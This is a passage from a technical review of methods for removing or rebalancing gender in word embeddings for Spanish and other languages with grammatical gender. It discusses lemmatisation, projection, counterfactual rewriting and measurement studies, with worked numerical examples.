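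After lemmatisation, the association between grammatical gender and words for men and women fell below 0.2 in every set of vectors. The career and family bias also fell in German and, more surprisingly, in English, which has no grammatical gender to remove. It probably fell in English because the researchers had also replaced the English pronouns with the single form *he*. The program can then no longer distinguish words that often occur near *she* from words that often occur near *he*, so some of the evidence for the stereotype disappears. This side effect is useful for reducing bias but is a problem for researchers who want to measure it.

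McCurdy and Serbetçi regard the grammatical associations as artefacts of words like *el* and *la*, and warn that these could distort the output of other programs. In their example, the translation service Yandex translated *table* in "the table is hard" as the masculine German word *Tisch*, the piece of furniture, but in "the table is soft" as the feminine *Tabelle*, a table of figures. They admit that they do not know the cause, so the example illustrates their concern but is not evidence for it.

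Lemmatising everything removes a lot of useful information. *Enfermera* becomes *enfermero*, so the two forms no longer have separate vectors, and differences of number and tense disappear along with gender. Gender is arbitrary for a thing, as Gonen and colleagues point out, but number is not, since *mesas* refers to more than one table. The subtitle corpus was also very small, with fewer than 3 million words per language, and the researchers did not check whether the lemmatised vectors were useful for other purposes.

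### Neutralising only the context words

Gonen and colleagues found a way to remove gender from the words around a noun without merging the noun's forms. Their method relies on word2vec using each word in two roles. As a target, a word receives the vector that people later use. As a context word, it only helps shape the vectors of nearby words. Agreement enters a noun's vector through the context words, so changing those is enough.

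In Italian, *una gita lunga* means "a long trip" and *un viaggio lungo* means "a long journey". Ordinary training gives *gita* the context words *una* and *lunga*, and *viaggio* gets *un* and *lungo*. If the program changes every context word to its feminine form, both nouns occur with *una* and *lunga*, so their vectors can move closer together, and the context words keep their number and tense. The program can instead lemmatise the context words, which removes their number and tense but still leaves a separate vector for every form of every target word.

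Both versions need a morphological analyser, a program or dictionary that lists the possible lemmas and grammatical features of each word. The first attempts worked poorly because flaws in the analysis let gender information back in.

Some gender information remained in Italian because of how the dictionary assigned lemmas. *Delle* and *dei* are the feminine and masculine plural of "of the", but the dictionary gives them different lemmas, *della* and *del*, so feminine nouns still appeared next to a different word from masculine nouns after lemmatisation. Changing feminine words to masculine failed too, because the program searched for a masculine form with the lemma *della* and found none. Lemmatisation at first removed 12.5 per cent of the gender effect in Italian. When the team matched such words by hand, that change alone raised the figure to 68.75 per cent.

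Differences in word frequency also revealed the gender of nouns. *Delle* has two masculine counterparts, *dei* and *degli*, depending on the next sound, and *dei* is much more common. If the program always changes *delle* to *degli*, feminine nouns end up surrounded by *degli* while most masculine nouns still occur with *dei*, so the two groups remain distinguishable. The researchers therefore made the program choose the counterpart closest in frequency to the original word. Changing everything to the feminine worked even better, probably because *dei* and *degli* both become *delle*, so the program doesn't have to choose.

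Ambiguous words were harder to fix. The German *eine* (a) is usually feminine but has a rare masculine reading, so a program that changes words to the masculine treats it as already masculine and leaves it alone. Replacing such words with their lemmas did not help, and in German, lemmatising all the context words worked better. In Italian, *usato* and *usata* (used) can each belong to the lemma *usare* or *usato*. If the program always uses one lemma for each form, it may give the two forms different lemmas and so preserve the gender distinction. The team had it choose a lemma at random at each occurrence, which gives both forms the same mixture of lemmas and improved the results of Italian lemmatisation by 25 per cent.

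To measure success, Gonen and colleagues returned to the gap in average similarity between same-gender and different-gender pairs, and calculated how much of its excess over the English gap the method had removed:

reduction = 1 − (gap after − English gap) / (gap before − English gap)

For Italian this gives 1 − (0.013 − 0.009) / (0.057 − 0.009), or 91.67 per cent. Hard debiasing had managed 16.67 per cent.

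| Measure | Italian before | Italian after | German before | German after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity gap | 0.057 | 0.013 | 0.076 | 0.043 |
| Gap in English translations | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Word similarity, SimLex-999 | 0.280 | 0.288 | 0.343 | 0.356 |
| Word similarity, WordSim-353 | 0.548 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Correct translations into English (%) | 58.73 | 60.03 | 47.58 | 47.89 |
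| Correct translations from English (%) | 59.68 | 60.96 | 50.48 | 51.76 |

In German the reduction was 100 per cent. The naive versions, which changed context words to the masculine without the repairs, had achieved only 35.42 per cent in Italian and 12.12 per cent in German. The repairs do not account for all the improvement, because the final Italian version changes words to the feminine and the final German one lemmatises them. The researchers also report the best of several variants for each language, as measured on the same word pairs, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are. Even so, the method removed far more of the effect than any adjustment along a single gender direction could.

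The gains in quality are small, but all eight comparisons show an improvement. The lists of nearest neighbours show why. Before the change, the ten nearest neighbours of the Italian *vaso* (jar, masculine) included *vassoio* (tray) and *coperchio* (cover), both masculine. Afterwards, these were replaced by *ciotola* (bowl) and *brocca* (pitcher), which are feminine and closer in meaning to a jar.

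The method's effect on words for people is unclear. The team's hand-made list also pairs *lei* (she) with *lui* (he), so the context no longer shows which of the two pronouns occurred near a word. This makes no difference to *gita*. For *infermiera* (female nurse), it removes part of the evidence that the word refers to a woman, and for a word like *manager* it may remove part of a stereotype. Gonen and colleagues tested only Italian and German nouns for things. A Spanish version would need its own analyser, its own list of repairs and a new round of training.

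### Removing gender from finished vectors

Most people who use word vectors download them ready-made and cannot change the training text. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan designed a method for these users that works like INLP, but with grammatical gender as the label. They took nouns from text in which linguists had marked the gender of each word, discarded those for people and animals, and trained linear support vector classifiers on 6,000 of the rest. Such a classifier is trained to find the boundary that separates two groups by the widest margin. In each round, they removed the classifier's direction, d_g, from every vector in the vocabulary.

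They applied the method to fastText vectors for Spanish, French, Italian, German and Polish. At first the classifiers recognised a noun's gender with more than 96 per cent accuracy. After one round the average was still about 75 per cent, and it took up to 15 rounds to reach 50 per cent. Removing one direction therefore leaves much of the grammatical information in the vectors, which supports the doubt about Zhou and colleagues' single grammatical direction.

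The Spanish results were mixed. In the table, a positive score for a stereotype means that science or career words are closer to men.

| Measure (Spanish) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies solved (%) | 82 | 82 |
| Correlation with ratings of pleasantness | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant (effect size) | 1.67 | 1.60 |
| Instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant (effect size) | 1.08 | 1.12 |
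| Grammatical association (effect size) | 1.83 | 1.23 |
| Science and humanities (effect size) | −0.32 | 0.04 |
| Career and family (effect size) | 1.31 | 1.52 |

The first four rows indicate that the vectors kept their meaning. The analogies cover capital cities and family relations, such as "man is to woman as nephew is to niece", so the vectors seem to have kept the difference between male and female relatives. The method removes d_g from *sobrina* (niece) as well as from *mesa*, but it learned d_g from words for things, and the part of the difference that concerns people lies largely outside d_g.

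Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan measured the grammatical association with a version of WEAT whose targets are masculine and feminine nouns for things. They used pairs of nouns with similar meanings and opposite genders to keep stereotypes from affecting the results. After they tried to remove grammatical gender from the vectors, the effect size in Spanish fell from 1.83 to 1.23 and remained statistically significant. In French, German and Italian, it fell to between 0.30 and 0.58 and was no longer significant. They conclude that they may have removed only part of the grammatical gender from the Spanish and Polish vectors.

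The Spanish improvement is larger than those two effect sizes suggest. WEAT divides the difference between the two groups by the spread of all the words together, and that spread includes the difference itself. If the groups are equally large, Δ is the difference between their averages and σ is the spread within each group, then

d = Δ / √(σ² + Δ²/4)

Solving for Δ/σ gives 4.5 when d is 1.83 and 1.6 when d is 1.23. The difference between masculine and feminine nouns, relative to the variation within each group, therefore fell by about two thirds, although the effect size fell by only one third. But a difference of 1.6 times the variation within each group is still large, which is odd because a classifier can no longer predict gender from these vectors. One possible reason is that the association test uses nouns from another list, and the directions that separate the first 6,000 nouns by gender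 do not capture everything that separates the others.

The similarity gap shows much the same pattern. Measured by Gonen and colleagues' formula, the method closed 40 per cent of the gap in Spanish, 61 per cent in Italian and 21 per cent in German. Gonen and colleagues' own method closed 92 per cent in Italian and 100 per cent in German. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan say the two sets of results cannot be compared because the vectors come from different text, and an exact ranking would be unfair. But the difference is large enough to suggest that keeping gender out during training is easier than removing it later.

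A noun's spelling might be part of why its gender is hard to remove. FastText builds a word's vector partly from fragments of the word, so the *-a* of *mesa* can indicate gender even where the context does not. When the researchers repeated the work with word2vec vectors, which ignore spelling, they needed fewer rounds to bring the classifier down to chance accuracy. But gender was again hardest to remove in Spanish and Polish, and the quality of the vectors fell slightly.

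### Why a measured stereotype can rise after removal

Both Spanish stereotype scores rose after grammatical gender was removed, as did all eight scores in the other four languages. The average increase across the five languages was 0.24. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan argue that the stereotypes were already in the vectors and that grammatical gender had been masking them, so the higher scores don't mean that the method made the vectors more biased.

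Their Spanish word lists show how this can happen. The words for sciences, such as *astronomía* and *astrofísica*, are all feminine. The humanities list is mostly feminine but includes the masculine *periodismo* (journalism), *baile* (dancing) and *dibujo* (drawing). Grammatical gender therefore pulls the sciences toward the words for women more strongly than it pulls the humanities, which is the opposite of the stereotype.

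Suppose, with invented numbers, that a positive score means closer to men and that the stereotype contributes +0.01 to each science word and −0.01 to each humanities word. Grammar contributes +0.06 to masculine nouns and −0.06 to feminine ones, and a quarter of the humanities words are masculine. The averages are then

- science: 0.01 − 0.06 = −0.05
- humanities: −0.01 + (0.25 × 0.06) − (0.75 × 0.06) = −0.04

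Science minus humanities is −0.01, so science scores as the more female subject. Without the grammatical contributions, the difference is 0.01 − (−0.01) = +0.02. Removing them raises the score without changing the stereotype.

The career and family lists are unbalanced in a similar way. Four of the six career words are feminine nouns (*carrera*, *corporación*, *oficina*, *gestión*), compared with two of the six family words (*boda*, *familia*). Removing grammatical differences also reduces the spread among the words, which can raise the effect size by shrinking its denominator. Each list has only six words, fewer than the researchers' own minimum of eight, so one or two nouns can noticeably influence the result.

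The direction of the change therefore depends on the word lists. If the science words had been mostly masculine, grammar would have exaggerated the stereotype, and removing grammatical gender would have lowered the score. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan acknowledge this. As an outside check, they compared the vectors with results from the psychological test on which WEAT is modelled. In that test, people in all five countries or language groups associated men with science and with careers. After they removed grammatical gender, eight of the ten scores agreed with the human results in direction and counted as evidence of the stereotype. The exceptions were the science scores for Spanish and Polish.

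The Spanish science score of 0.04 (p = 0.46) is effectively zero, while the test on people in Spain gave 0.33. The researchers suggest that the vectors may reflect greater equality in Spain, where women made up 47 per cent of scientists and engineers in 2021. They also note that men historically dominated the humanities. Leftover grammatical gender is a simpler explanation, because the Spanish vectors still contained a strong grammatical association, which would shift the science list, whose words are all feminine, towards women.

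The word *fuerza* (strength) is a similar case. Strength is a stereotypically male trait, but before the removal *fuerza* was strongly associated with words for women, with an effect size of 1.0. Afterwards the effect size was −0.01, whereas a clearly negative number would have meant an association with men. The removal took away a misleading female association but did not reveal a male stereotype.

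The career score of 1.52 shows that removing grammatical gender does not remove social bias, so a program that uses the cleaned Spanish vectors will still associate careers more with men. Removing the social bias as well takes a second step, such as one of the English methods. That step should be safer once grammatical gender is removed, because a gender direction computed from *hijo* and *hija* would contain less grammatical agreement, but Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan were interested in measurement and did not try it.

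### What agreement needs

The main objection to removing grammatical gender is that programs use it to write correct sentences. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024) provide the most relevant evidence in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models*, because they changed only the word vectors. They trained two small French language models, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads one word at a time) and a transformer (the type behind current chatbots). Then they invented nouns by averaging the vectors of two similar words of opposite gender, such as *bague* (ring, feminine) and *bracelet* (masculine).

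The researchers trained the models on one to ten sentences containing an invented noun with *le* or *la*, adjusting only the word vectors. They then tested whether the models predicted *vert* or *verte* (green) after the noun. After a single example, the LSTM chose the right form 96.5 per cent of the time for masculine nouns and 82.4 per cent for feminine ones. A small change to the vectors was therefore enough to determine the form of an adjective that had never appeared with that noun in training.

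Sukumaran and colleagues caution that a noun's gender may not be stored in its vector alone. The transformer also made large changes to the vector for *le*, even when *le* did not occur in the examples. A program may be able to infer a noun's gender from an article earlier in the sentence, but not when it has to choose the article itself, as when translating *the table* into Spanish. Both models also favoured the masculine. If a program defaults to the masculine when a vector contains no gender, removing gender could make its output more masculine instead of neutral. Nobody has tested this on the vectors that Gonen and colleagues or Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan produced.

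Experiments on grammatical number support the objection. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) erased the difference between singular and plural from BERT's internal vectors, and the model became worse at choosing the right verb form. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the features that mark an English noun as plural, and the models then produced singular verbs.

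*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found similar features for gender in two large language models. One of these features was among the most influential for gender in all 15 of the tested languages that inflect for it. Changing a single feature while a model translated often changed the gender of the result, for example from a feminine to a masculine pronoun, though some attempts failed or produced nonsense. Current models therefore use such information when they generate text.

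The quality tests run after removal all measure meaning, as did those for the transferred English methods, so their good scores do not answer this objection. The scores would stay the same if the vectors had lost all information about agreement, and they might even improve, since gender is only noise in such tasks. Only the fall in classification accuracy to 50 per cent bears on grammar, and it suggests that the loss is severe.

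Removing grammatical gender is therefore a good choice for measuring bias, searching documents or comparing word meanings, but a poor one for any program that has to write Spanish. Even in the tasks where removal works well, nouns for people need separate treatment. For this reason, Xiao and Li, who work on contextual embeddings, judge a correction both by how much grammatical gender it removes from nouns for things and by how well it keeps pairs like *profesor* and *profesora* distinct.

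## The view that the training text should be rebalanced

Word vectors are learned from text, so a stereotype in the vector for *enfermera* must come from the sentences that contain the word. Some researchers therefore prefer to correct the sentences and then train on them in the usual way. Lemmatising also changes the text before training, but it deletes grammatical gender. Rebalancing keeps every article and adjective in agreement with its noun and changes only how often women and men appear in each role.

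In principle, rebalancing the training text suits Spanish better than a projection does. Suppose every sentence about an *enfermero* had a twin about an *enfermera*, and vice versa. The two nouns would occur equally often and in matching contexts, so their vectors should end up about equally far from the middle. Zhou and colleagues' Shift method produces the same result by adjusting the vectors directly. *Luna* would still occur with *la* and keep its grammatical gender. But for each sentence that mentions the moon near a woman, another would mention it near a man, so any association with women beyond the grammatical one should fade. These results depend on producing the twins correctly.

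### Why swapping words fails in Spanish

Counterfactual data augmentation, which Kaiji Lu and colleagues proposed in 2018, is easy in English. A program only has to swap each gendered word for its counterpart, so it adds *she is an engineer* to match *he is an engineer*. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019), Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues cite an English experiment in which such swaps reduced stereotyping in a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to, without harming its performance.

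The same method fails on *el enfermero cansado dejó la llave en la mesa* (the tired nurse left the key on the table). Swapping only the noun gives *el enfermera cansado*, where the article and adjective have the wrong gender. Adding *el* and *la* to the swap list corrects the first article but makes the other two wrong, giving *el llave* and *el mesa*. The correct feminine version is *la enfermera cansada dejó la llave en la mesa*, which changes three words but keeps *la* before *llave* and *mesa*. A list of word pairs isn't enough to produce this sentence, because whether an article should change depends on which noun it belongs to.

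Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, counted such errors in Maltese, which also has grammatical gender. They translated an English list into 193 pairs of words and applied it to 411,000 sentences. In a sample of 200 rewritten sentences, 25.5 per cent contained grammatical errors. Further training on this text still lowered the CrowS-Pairs score of a Maltese version of BERT from 55.4 to 49.2, where 50 is neutral. A good bias score is therefore no evidence that the rewriting worked. Galea and Borg also report that Bartl and colleagues, who replaced sentences instead of adding copies, had less success in German than in English.

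### Rewriting a sentence through its grammatical tree

Zmigrod and colleagues designed a method that changes the words that agree with the chosen noun and leaves the others alone. On the nurse's sentence it works like this:

1. Analyse the sentence. A parser links each word to the word it depends on. *El* and *cansado* link to *enfermero*, one *la* links to *llave* and the other to *mesa*, and the three nouns link to the verb *dejó*. The program also records each word's dictionary form, part of speech and grammatical tags, such as masculine and singular.
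2. Change the gender tag of a noun for a person. *Enfermero* becomes feminine.
3. Infer which other tags have to change with it.
4. Reinflect the words. A separate model turns a dictionary form and a tag into a finished word, for example *cansado* and "feminine singular" into *cansada*. In Spanish this model was right 97.8 per cent of the time.

The third step was the new contribution. It uses a Markov random field, a probability model in which each item directly affects only its neighbours. Here the neighbours are words that share a link in the tree. For a tree T with parts of speech p, the probability of a sequence of tags m is proportional to a product over all the links:

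Pr(m | T, p) ∝ Π φ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ)

For a link of type ℓ between words i and j, ψ scores how well their tags fit together. The program learns these scores from treebanks (collections of sentences that linguists have parsed and tagged), so it needs no examples of rewritten sentences. The other factor, φ, favours leaving words as they are. It equals α, a number above 1, if word i keeps its original tag, and 1 if the tag changes.

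Zmigrod and colleagues multiply the score by α, about 2.7, for each word whose gender is left unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ψ is 10 when an article or adjective agrees with its noun and 0.5 when it doesn't. With *enfermero* now feminine, leaving *cansado* masculine scores 2.7 × 0.5 = 1.35 and changing it scores 1 × 10 = 10, so the adjective changes, as does *el*. For *la llave*, leaving both words alone scores 2.7 × 2.7 × 10 = 73, changing both scores 10, and changing only one scores 1.35, so both stay feminine. Changing the nurse's gender could affect the key only through the verb, and *dejó* isn't marked for gender. In Hebrew, where verbs also agree in gender, the verb would have to change.

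Native speakers rewrote 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand to test this. In the table, precision is the share of the program's changes that were right, and recall is the share of the necessary changes it made. The simple handwritten rules cover only the best-known kinds of agreement, which in Spanish means articles and adjectives linked to a noun.

| Language and method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1, combining both (%) | Correct word forms (%) |
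|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, simple rules | 97.0 | 51.5 | 67.2 | 86.3 |
| Spanish, Markov random field | 92.7 | 74.0 | 82.3 | 89.5 |
| Hebrew, simple rules | 89.0 | 40.1 | 55.3 | 83.6 |
| Hebrew, Markov random field | 87.1 | 62.4 | 72.7 | 86.8 |

Tag accuracy, in the last column, overstates how well the method works. Together, the precision, recall and tag accuracy that Zmigrod and colleagues report imply that only about a fifth of the tested words had to change, so a program that changed nothing would have got about 80 per cent of the tags right. Recall is more informative. By that measure, the method missed a quarter of the necessary changes in Spanish.

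Many of the misses involve two nouns for the same person. In *él es un ingeniero y escritor* (he is an engineer and a writer), the program changes *ingeniero* to *ingeniera* but may leave *escritor* masculine. Two nouns joined by *y* can differ in gender, as in "a father and a daughter", and the model has no information about whether they refer to the same person. Adding that information would create loops in the tree, so the program could no longer calculate the best tags exactly.

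### Effects on stereotypes and grammar

To test whether the new text reduces stereotyping, Zmigrod and colleagues took a million Wikipedia sentences in each of Spanish, French, Italian and Hebrew. They rewrote those that contained a noun from a prepared list of words for people. The list had 259 pairs in Spanish and matched a fifth of the sentences. They then trained one language model on the original text, one on text with naive swaps and one on text from their own method.

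They tested language models because they believed that the standard measures of stereotyping in word vectors don't work for languages like Spanish. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence of whether rebalancing makes the vectors for *enfermero* and *enfermera* symmetrical.

The researchers measure stereotyping as the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a phrase like *el ingeniero bueno* (the good male engineer) and that of *la ingeniera buena*. Zero means the model assigns both phrases the same probability. They measure grammar by comparing correct phrases with incorrect ones like *el ingeniera bueno*, and a higher score is better. The figures below are calculated from the probabilities the researchers list for *engineer*.

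| Measure (Spanish, *engineer*) | Original text | Naive swap | Markov random field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping, with *good* | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Stereotyping, with *smart* | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Stereotyping, with *beautiful* | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Grammar, average of the three | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.7 |

If these are natural logarithms, the model was about 40 times as likely to make the good engineer a man as a woman before the rewriting, and about 7 times as likely after it. The paper reports a stereotyping score of 6.2 for the naive swap with *good*, but its probabilities give 3.9. With the other two adjectives, naive swapping reduced the stereotype slightly more than the careful method did, but it did much worse on grammar. After naive swapping, the model rated *el ingeniera* as more likely than *el ingeniero* with every adjective, presumably because the swap had introduced many such errors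 into the text.

Across all the tested nouns, the method reduced stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. It preserved grammar well except in Hebrew, where the rewriting was least accurate, so the claim in the paper's summary that no grammaticality is lost is slightly overstated.

The Spanish result is encouraging, but the test was easy. It used the same nouns that the method had rewritten, in phrases made of an article, a noun and an adjective, and the program handles the links between these words best. Errors further along a sentence, such as the unchanged *escritor*, could not affect the score. Since the method adds a matching sentence about an *ingeniera* for every sentence about an *ingeniero*, a perfect rewriter should bring the score close to zero. The remaining 2.0 probably reflects some of the changes the program missed.

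### How unbalanced Spanish text is

Copying every sentence about a person is an imprecise remedy if nobody knows how unbalanced the text was. A program can measure the imbalance in English by counting words like *he*, *she*, *man* and *woman*, but in Spanish this count would miss most of the evidence, which is in nouns like *presidente* and *enfermera*. Counting all masculine and feminine nouns would include words for objects such as tables and cars. Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024) therefore used a language model in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*. For each sentence, the model lists the nouns and pronouns and labels each one as referring to a person or not, and as masculine or feminine.

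GPT-4 Turbo, the best of five models, achieved an F-score of 90.2 per cent on 100 Spanish sentences that the team had labelled by hand. For Valencian, which has far less text available, the figure was 84.4. These scores cover all nouns and pronouns, though, and only about one in seven of those in the Spanish samples referred to a person, so the accuracy on words for people could be higher or lower.

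The team then analysed two random samples of 1,000 sentences from each of four Spanish collections.

| Collection | Kind of text | Masculine references to people per feminine one |
|---|---|---|
| Europarl | European Parliament proceedings | 4.0 and 3.9 |
| CCAligned | Web pages | 4.0 and 4.5 |
| Global Voices | News and stories from an international site | 4.5 and 4.4 |
| WMT-News | News | 6.0 and 5.2 |

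Valencian official and parliamentary documents had lower ratios of 2.0 to 2.9. Nouns for things were almost balanced in the Spanish samples, at about 1.1 masculine words for each feminine one, so the imbalance isn't a general property of Spanish grammar.

The count classes *los profesores* as male even when the teachers include women. This raises the ratio of male to female references, so a ratio of four to one does not mean that the text mentions four men for every woman. Derner and colleagues reasonably argue that guidelines now prefer *profesores y profesoras*, which makes the generic masculine itself a form of under-representation. The count also lowers the ratio by treating *persona* (person), *gente* (people) and *víctima* (victim) as female because the words are feminine. Such words made up nearly a quarter of the feminine references in the Spanish samples. Without them and their masculine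 counterparts, such as *individuo*, the overall ratio would rise from 4.6 to 5.9.

Mentioning men and women equally often would not remove stereotypes. Derner and colleagues give the example of a text with five male doctors and five female nurses, which is balanced but stereotyped. Counterfactual augmentation would add five female doctors and five male nurses. Adding stories about women would correct the total number of mentions but could leave the professions as they were.

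The team's own experiment tested the simpler kind of rebalancing. GPT-4o wrote 5,000 Spanish sentences of stories about men only, 5,000 about women only and 5,000 about both, and the team briefly trained three small open language models further, each on one of these sets. Before this training, the models' Spanish stories contained 2.8 to 3.4 masculine references to people for each feminine one. Training on the balanced stories lowered this to about 2, and training on the stories about women lowered it to about 1.1. Balanced additions were not enough because they only diluted what the models had already learned. The models were both trained and tested on stories, so the change may not extend to other kinds of text. The experiment also did not check whether the models still tended to make nurses women.

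### From parsers to language models

Later rewriting systems rely less on parsers. *Generating Gender Augmented Data for NLP* (2021) describes a neural network trained on pairs of Spanish sentences such as *estoy confundido* and *estoy confundida* (I am confused). Zmigrod and colleagues' method would leave these sentences unchanged because they contain no noun to change, but in conversation a speaker's gender often appears only in an adjective. The researchers collected the pairs with a part-of-speech tagger and some knowledge of Spanish. The Arabic system in *User-Centric Gender Rewriting* (2022) first identifies the gender of each word and then rewrites only the words that conflict with the gender the user wants.

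Translated text offers a way to rebalance sentences that mention several people. The English sentence *the doctor was angry with the patient* doesn't specify either person's gender, but a Spanish translation has to. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) presents a program that finds people whose gender is ambiguous in the English, produces an all-masculine and an all-feminine Spanish version, and aligns each gendered word with the person it describes. *Doctora* and *enojada* (angry) can then be changed together without changing the patient's gender. The English also shows when a translation doesn't need rewriting, as when it uses *she*.

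Large language models can attempt the whole task from a single instruction. *MORPHOGEN*, a benchmark in which models put first-person sentences into the opposite gender in French, Arabic and Hindi, reports key limitations. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) tested translation from English into Spanish, German, Italian and Greek, and found that models could recognise when a neutral translation was appropriate but could not consistently produce one. Models have improved quickly since then, so these results are a poor guide to the abilities of the best current ones. *Gender Inclusive Language Generation*, a shared task announced in January 2026, invites systems for Spanish and four other languages.

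### What a correct twin can still get wrong

Changing the grammatical gender of a sentence to make a second copy can change its meaning. *Los ciudadanos votaron* (the citizens voted) normally covers everybody, but *las ciudadanas votaron* is about women only. The problem is common. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, examined 1,012 sentences that exist in both Spanish and English. They found references to people that reveal gender in 363 of the Spanish sentences and 155 of the English ones, and about 60 per cent of the 363 used the masculine generically. For word vectors the change of meaning may do some good, since *ciudadanas* then occurs in ordinary civic contexts and not only where a writer singled out women. But a model that is supposed to learn facts from the text would learn a false one from the changed sentence.

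One answer is to rewrite the generic masculine instead of mirroring it. The French system *GeNRe* (2025) replaces masculine generics with collective nouns, as a Spanish writer might replace *los profesores* with *el profesorado* (the teaching staff). *Man Made Language Models* (2025) found that masculine generics are widespread in language models' answers to everyday requests, and recommends rewriting them in training text.

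Names and facts cause other difficulties. Murillo and colleagues rewrote their Spanish sentences by hand, and a fifth of them contained a proper name. They could change *Cristina* to *Cristian*, but a sentence about the racing driver Fernando Alonso needed a plausible substitute, which the context did not always allow. A program that changes only nouns and adjectives would make the driver female but keep the name Fernando. It would also turn *la paciente embarazada* (the pregnant patient) into a pregnant man, which weakens the mostly factual association between pregnancy and women. Counterfactual augmentation separates facts from stereotypes only if somebody writes a list of exceptions.

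Ambiguous nouns can damage the vectors directly. Zmigrod and colleagues mention *alemán*, which means either a German man or the German language. *El alemán es difícil* (German is difficult) would gain a gender-swapped copy meaning that the German woman is difficult. Similarly, each swapped copy of a sentence about *el físico* (the male physicist) adds another *la física*, which can mean either the female physicist or physics, and this moves the vector for physics towards those of words about physicists.

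The amount of text can also grow quickly. Zmigrod and colleagues write a version for every combination of genders, so a sentence with two nouns for people has four versions and one with five has 32. A quarter of Murillo and colleagues' gendered Spanish sentences mentioned several people of marked gender. Rewriting the text also means training the vectors again, which is practical for static embeddings but not for a large language model. Galea and Borg, like Derner and colleagues, avoided training from scratch by continuing to train existing models.

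Most of these programs produce only masculine and feminine forms. They always pair *el enfermero* with *la enfermera*, so even a perfectly balanced text would include nobody who uses neither form. Neutral wording avoids the choice where it exists in Spanish. Some speakers of gendered languages use new endings instead, and Piergentili built a test of translation into Italian with such forms. But a word vector needs many examples of a word, and new endings are rare in existing text, so a rewriting program would have to supply nearly all the examples.

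## Can grammatical gender and social bias be separated?

Researchers have to identify grammatical gender in word vectors before they can either keep it or remove it. Zhou and colleagues estimate the grammatical part of a vector to preserve it, while Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan estimate it to remove it. Unless grammar can be distinguished from stereotype, any attempt to protect or delete one will also protect or damage the other.

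### What separation would require

Grammatical gender and social bias are separable in a useful sense if changing one leaves intact whatever depends on the other. Removing a stereotype should stop a translation program from defaulting to a female nurse, but the program should still produce the correct agreement in *la enfermera cansada*. Removing grammatical gender should stop a search engine from treating *mesa* and *luna* as similar because both are feminine, but the engine should still treat *madre* as a word for a woman.

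To separate grammatical gender from social bias, a researcher needs words in which one varies while the other stays the same. Spanish has thousands of such words for things but few for people.

| | For a man | For a woman | For a thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine noun | *padre*, *enfermero* | *personaje* (character in a story) | *libro*, *sol* |
| Feminine noun | *víctima* (victim) | *madre*, *enfermera* | *mesa*, *luna* |

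Nouns like *víctima* and *personaje*, which keep the same gender whoever they describe, are rare. For most nouns for people, grammatical gender matches the person's sex, so it is impossible to tell from the vectors alone whether *enfermera* differs from *enfermero* because of the words that agree with it or because of what it means. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by learning the grammatical direction mostly from nouns for things. Their method assumes that agreement affects nouns for things and nouns for people in the same way, which is uncertain because the article in *la estudiante* is the only sign that the student is a woman, while the article in *la mesa* has nothing to do with sex.

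For two-form nouns, a complete separation is impossible even in principle. If the vector for *enfermera* reveals that the nurse is a woman, it also reveals that the noun is feminine, because the one follows from the other. Perpendicular directions don't help. Take four words with invented positions, where the first number is semantic gender, the second is grammatical gender, and male and masculine are positive:

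- *enfermero* (0.3, 0.4) and *enfermera* (−0.3, −0.4)
- *profesor* (0.2, 0.4) and *profesora* (−0.2, −0.4)

Setting the second number to zero removes the grammatical direction. But the remaining numbers are 0.3, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.2, and their signs still identify the grammatical gender of all four words. This happens because the words' positions on the two axes are strongly correlated, even though the axes are at right angles.

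A right angle is even weaker evidence about causes, because subtracting the overlap between two directions produces one. Zhou and colleagues started with two directions whose cosine was 0.389 and subtracted the overlap. That overlap could exist because grammatical agreement affected the estimate of the semantic direction, in which case subtracting it is correct. Or a feminine article could make a thing seem slightly more female, in which case part of the overlap is a real association. The vectors are compatible with both explanations.

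Stereotypes about professions are easier to isolate than this suggests, because grammar is the same for every profession. Apart from stereotypes, *enfermera* and *ingeniera* lean female because they take feminine agreement and because they refer to women. If each of these factors contributes equally to both words, the difference between their leans reflects only the stereotypes about nursing and engineering. In real vectors the contributions will vary somewhat, for instance because *ingeniera* is rarer, but comparing professions still requires a much weaker assumption than separating grammar from meaning in a single word.

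### Xiao and Li's test on contextual embeddings

Xiao and Li made the most direct attempt to separate grammatical gender from social bias in June 2026, using contextual embeddings. They had a language model list common nouns for things, checked the lists by hand, and kept 5,988 nouns in Spanish and 5,998 in French, half masculine and half feminine. They put each noun in ten short templates that describe it as mentioned or observed in a text, and also collected sentences containing it from Wikipedia. The templates hold the topic constant, so masculine and feminine nouns should differ little except in grammar and meaning.

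Xiao and Li took vectors from the final layer of mBERT, XLM-RoBERTa, the Spanish model BETO and the French model CamemBERT. They estimated a grammatical direction d_g in three ways: the difference between the average masculine and average feminine vectors, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), and a linear support vector machine. In some runs they gave less weight to nouns that were already closer to words for men or women. They then subtracted from each vector its component along d_g.

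Two scores compare the gap between masculine and feminine words before and after the correction, the first for things and the second for pairs like *profesor* and *profesora*:

noun reduction = 1 − (gap after / gap before)

occupation preservation = gap after / gap before

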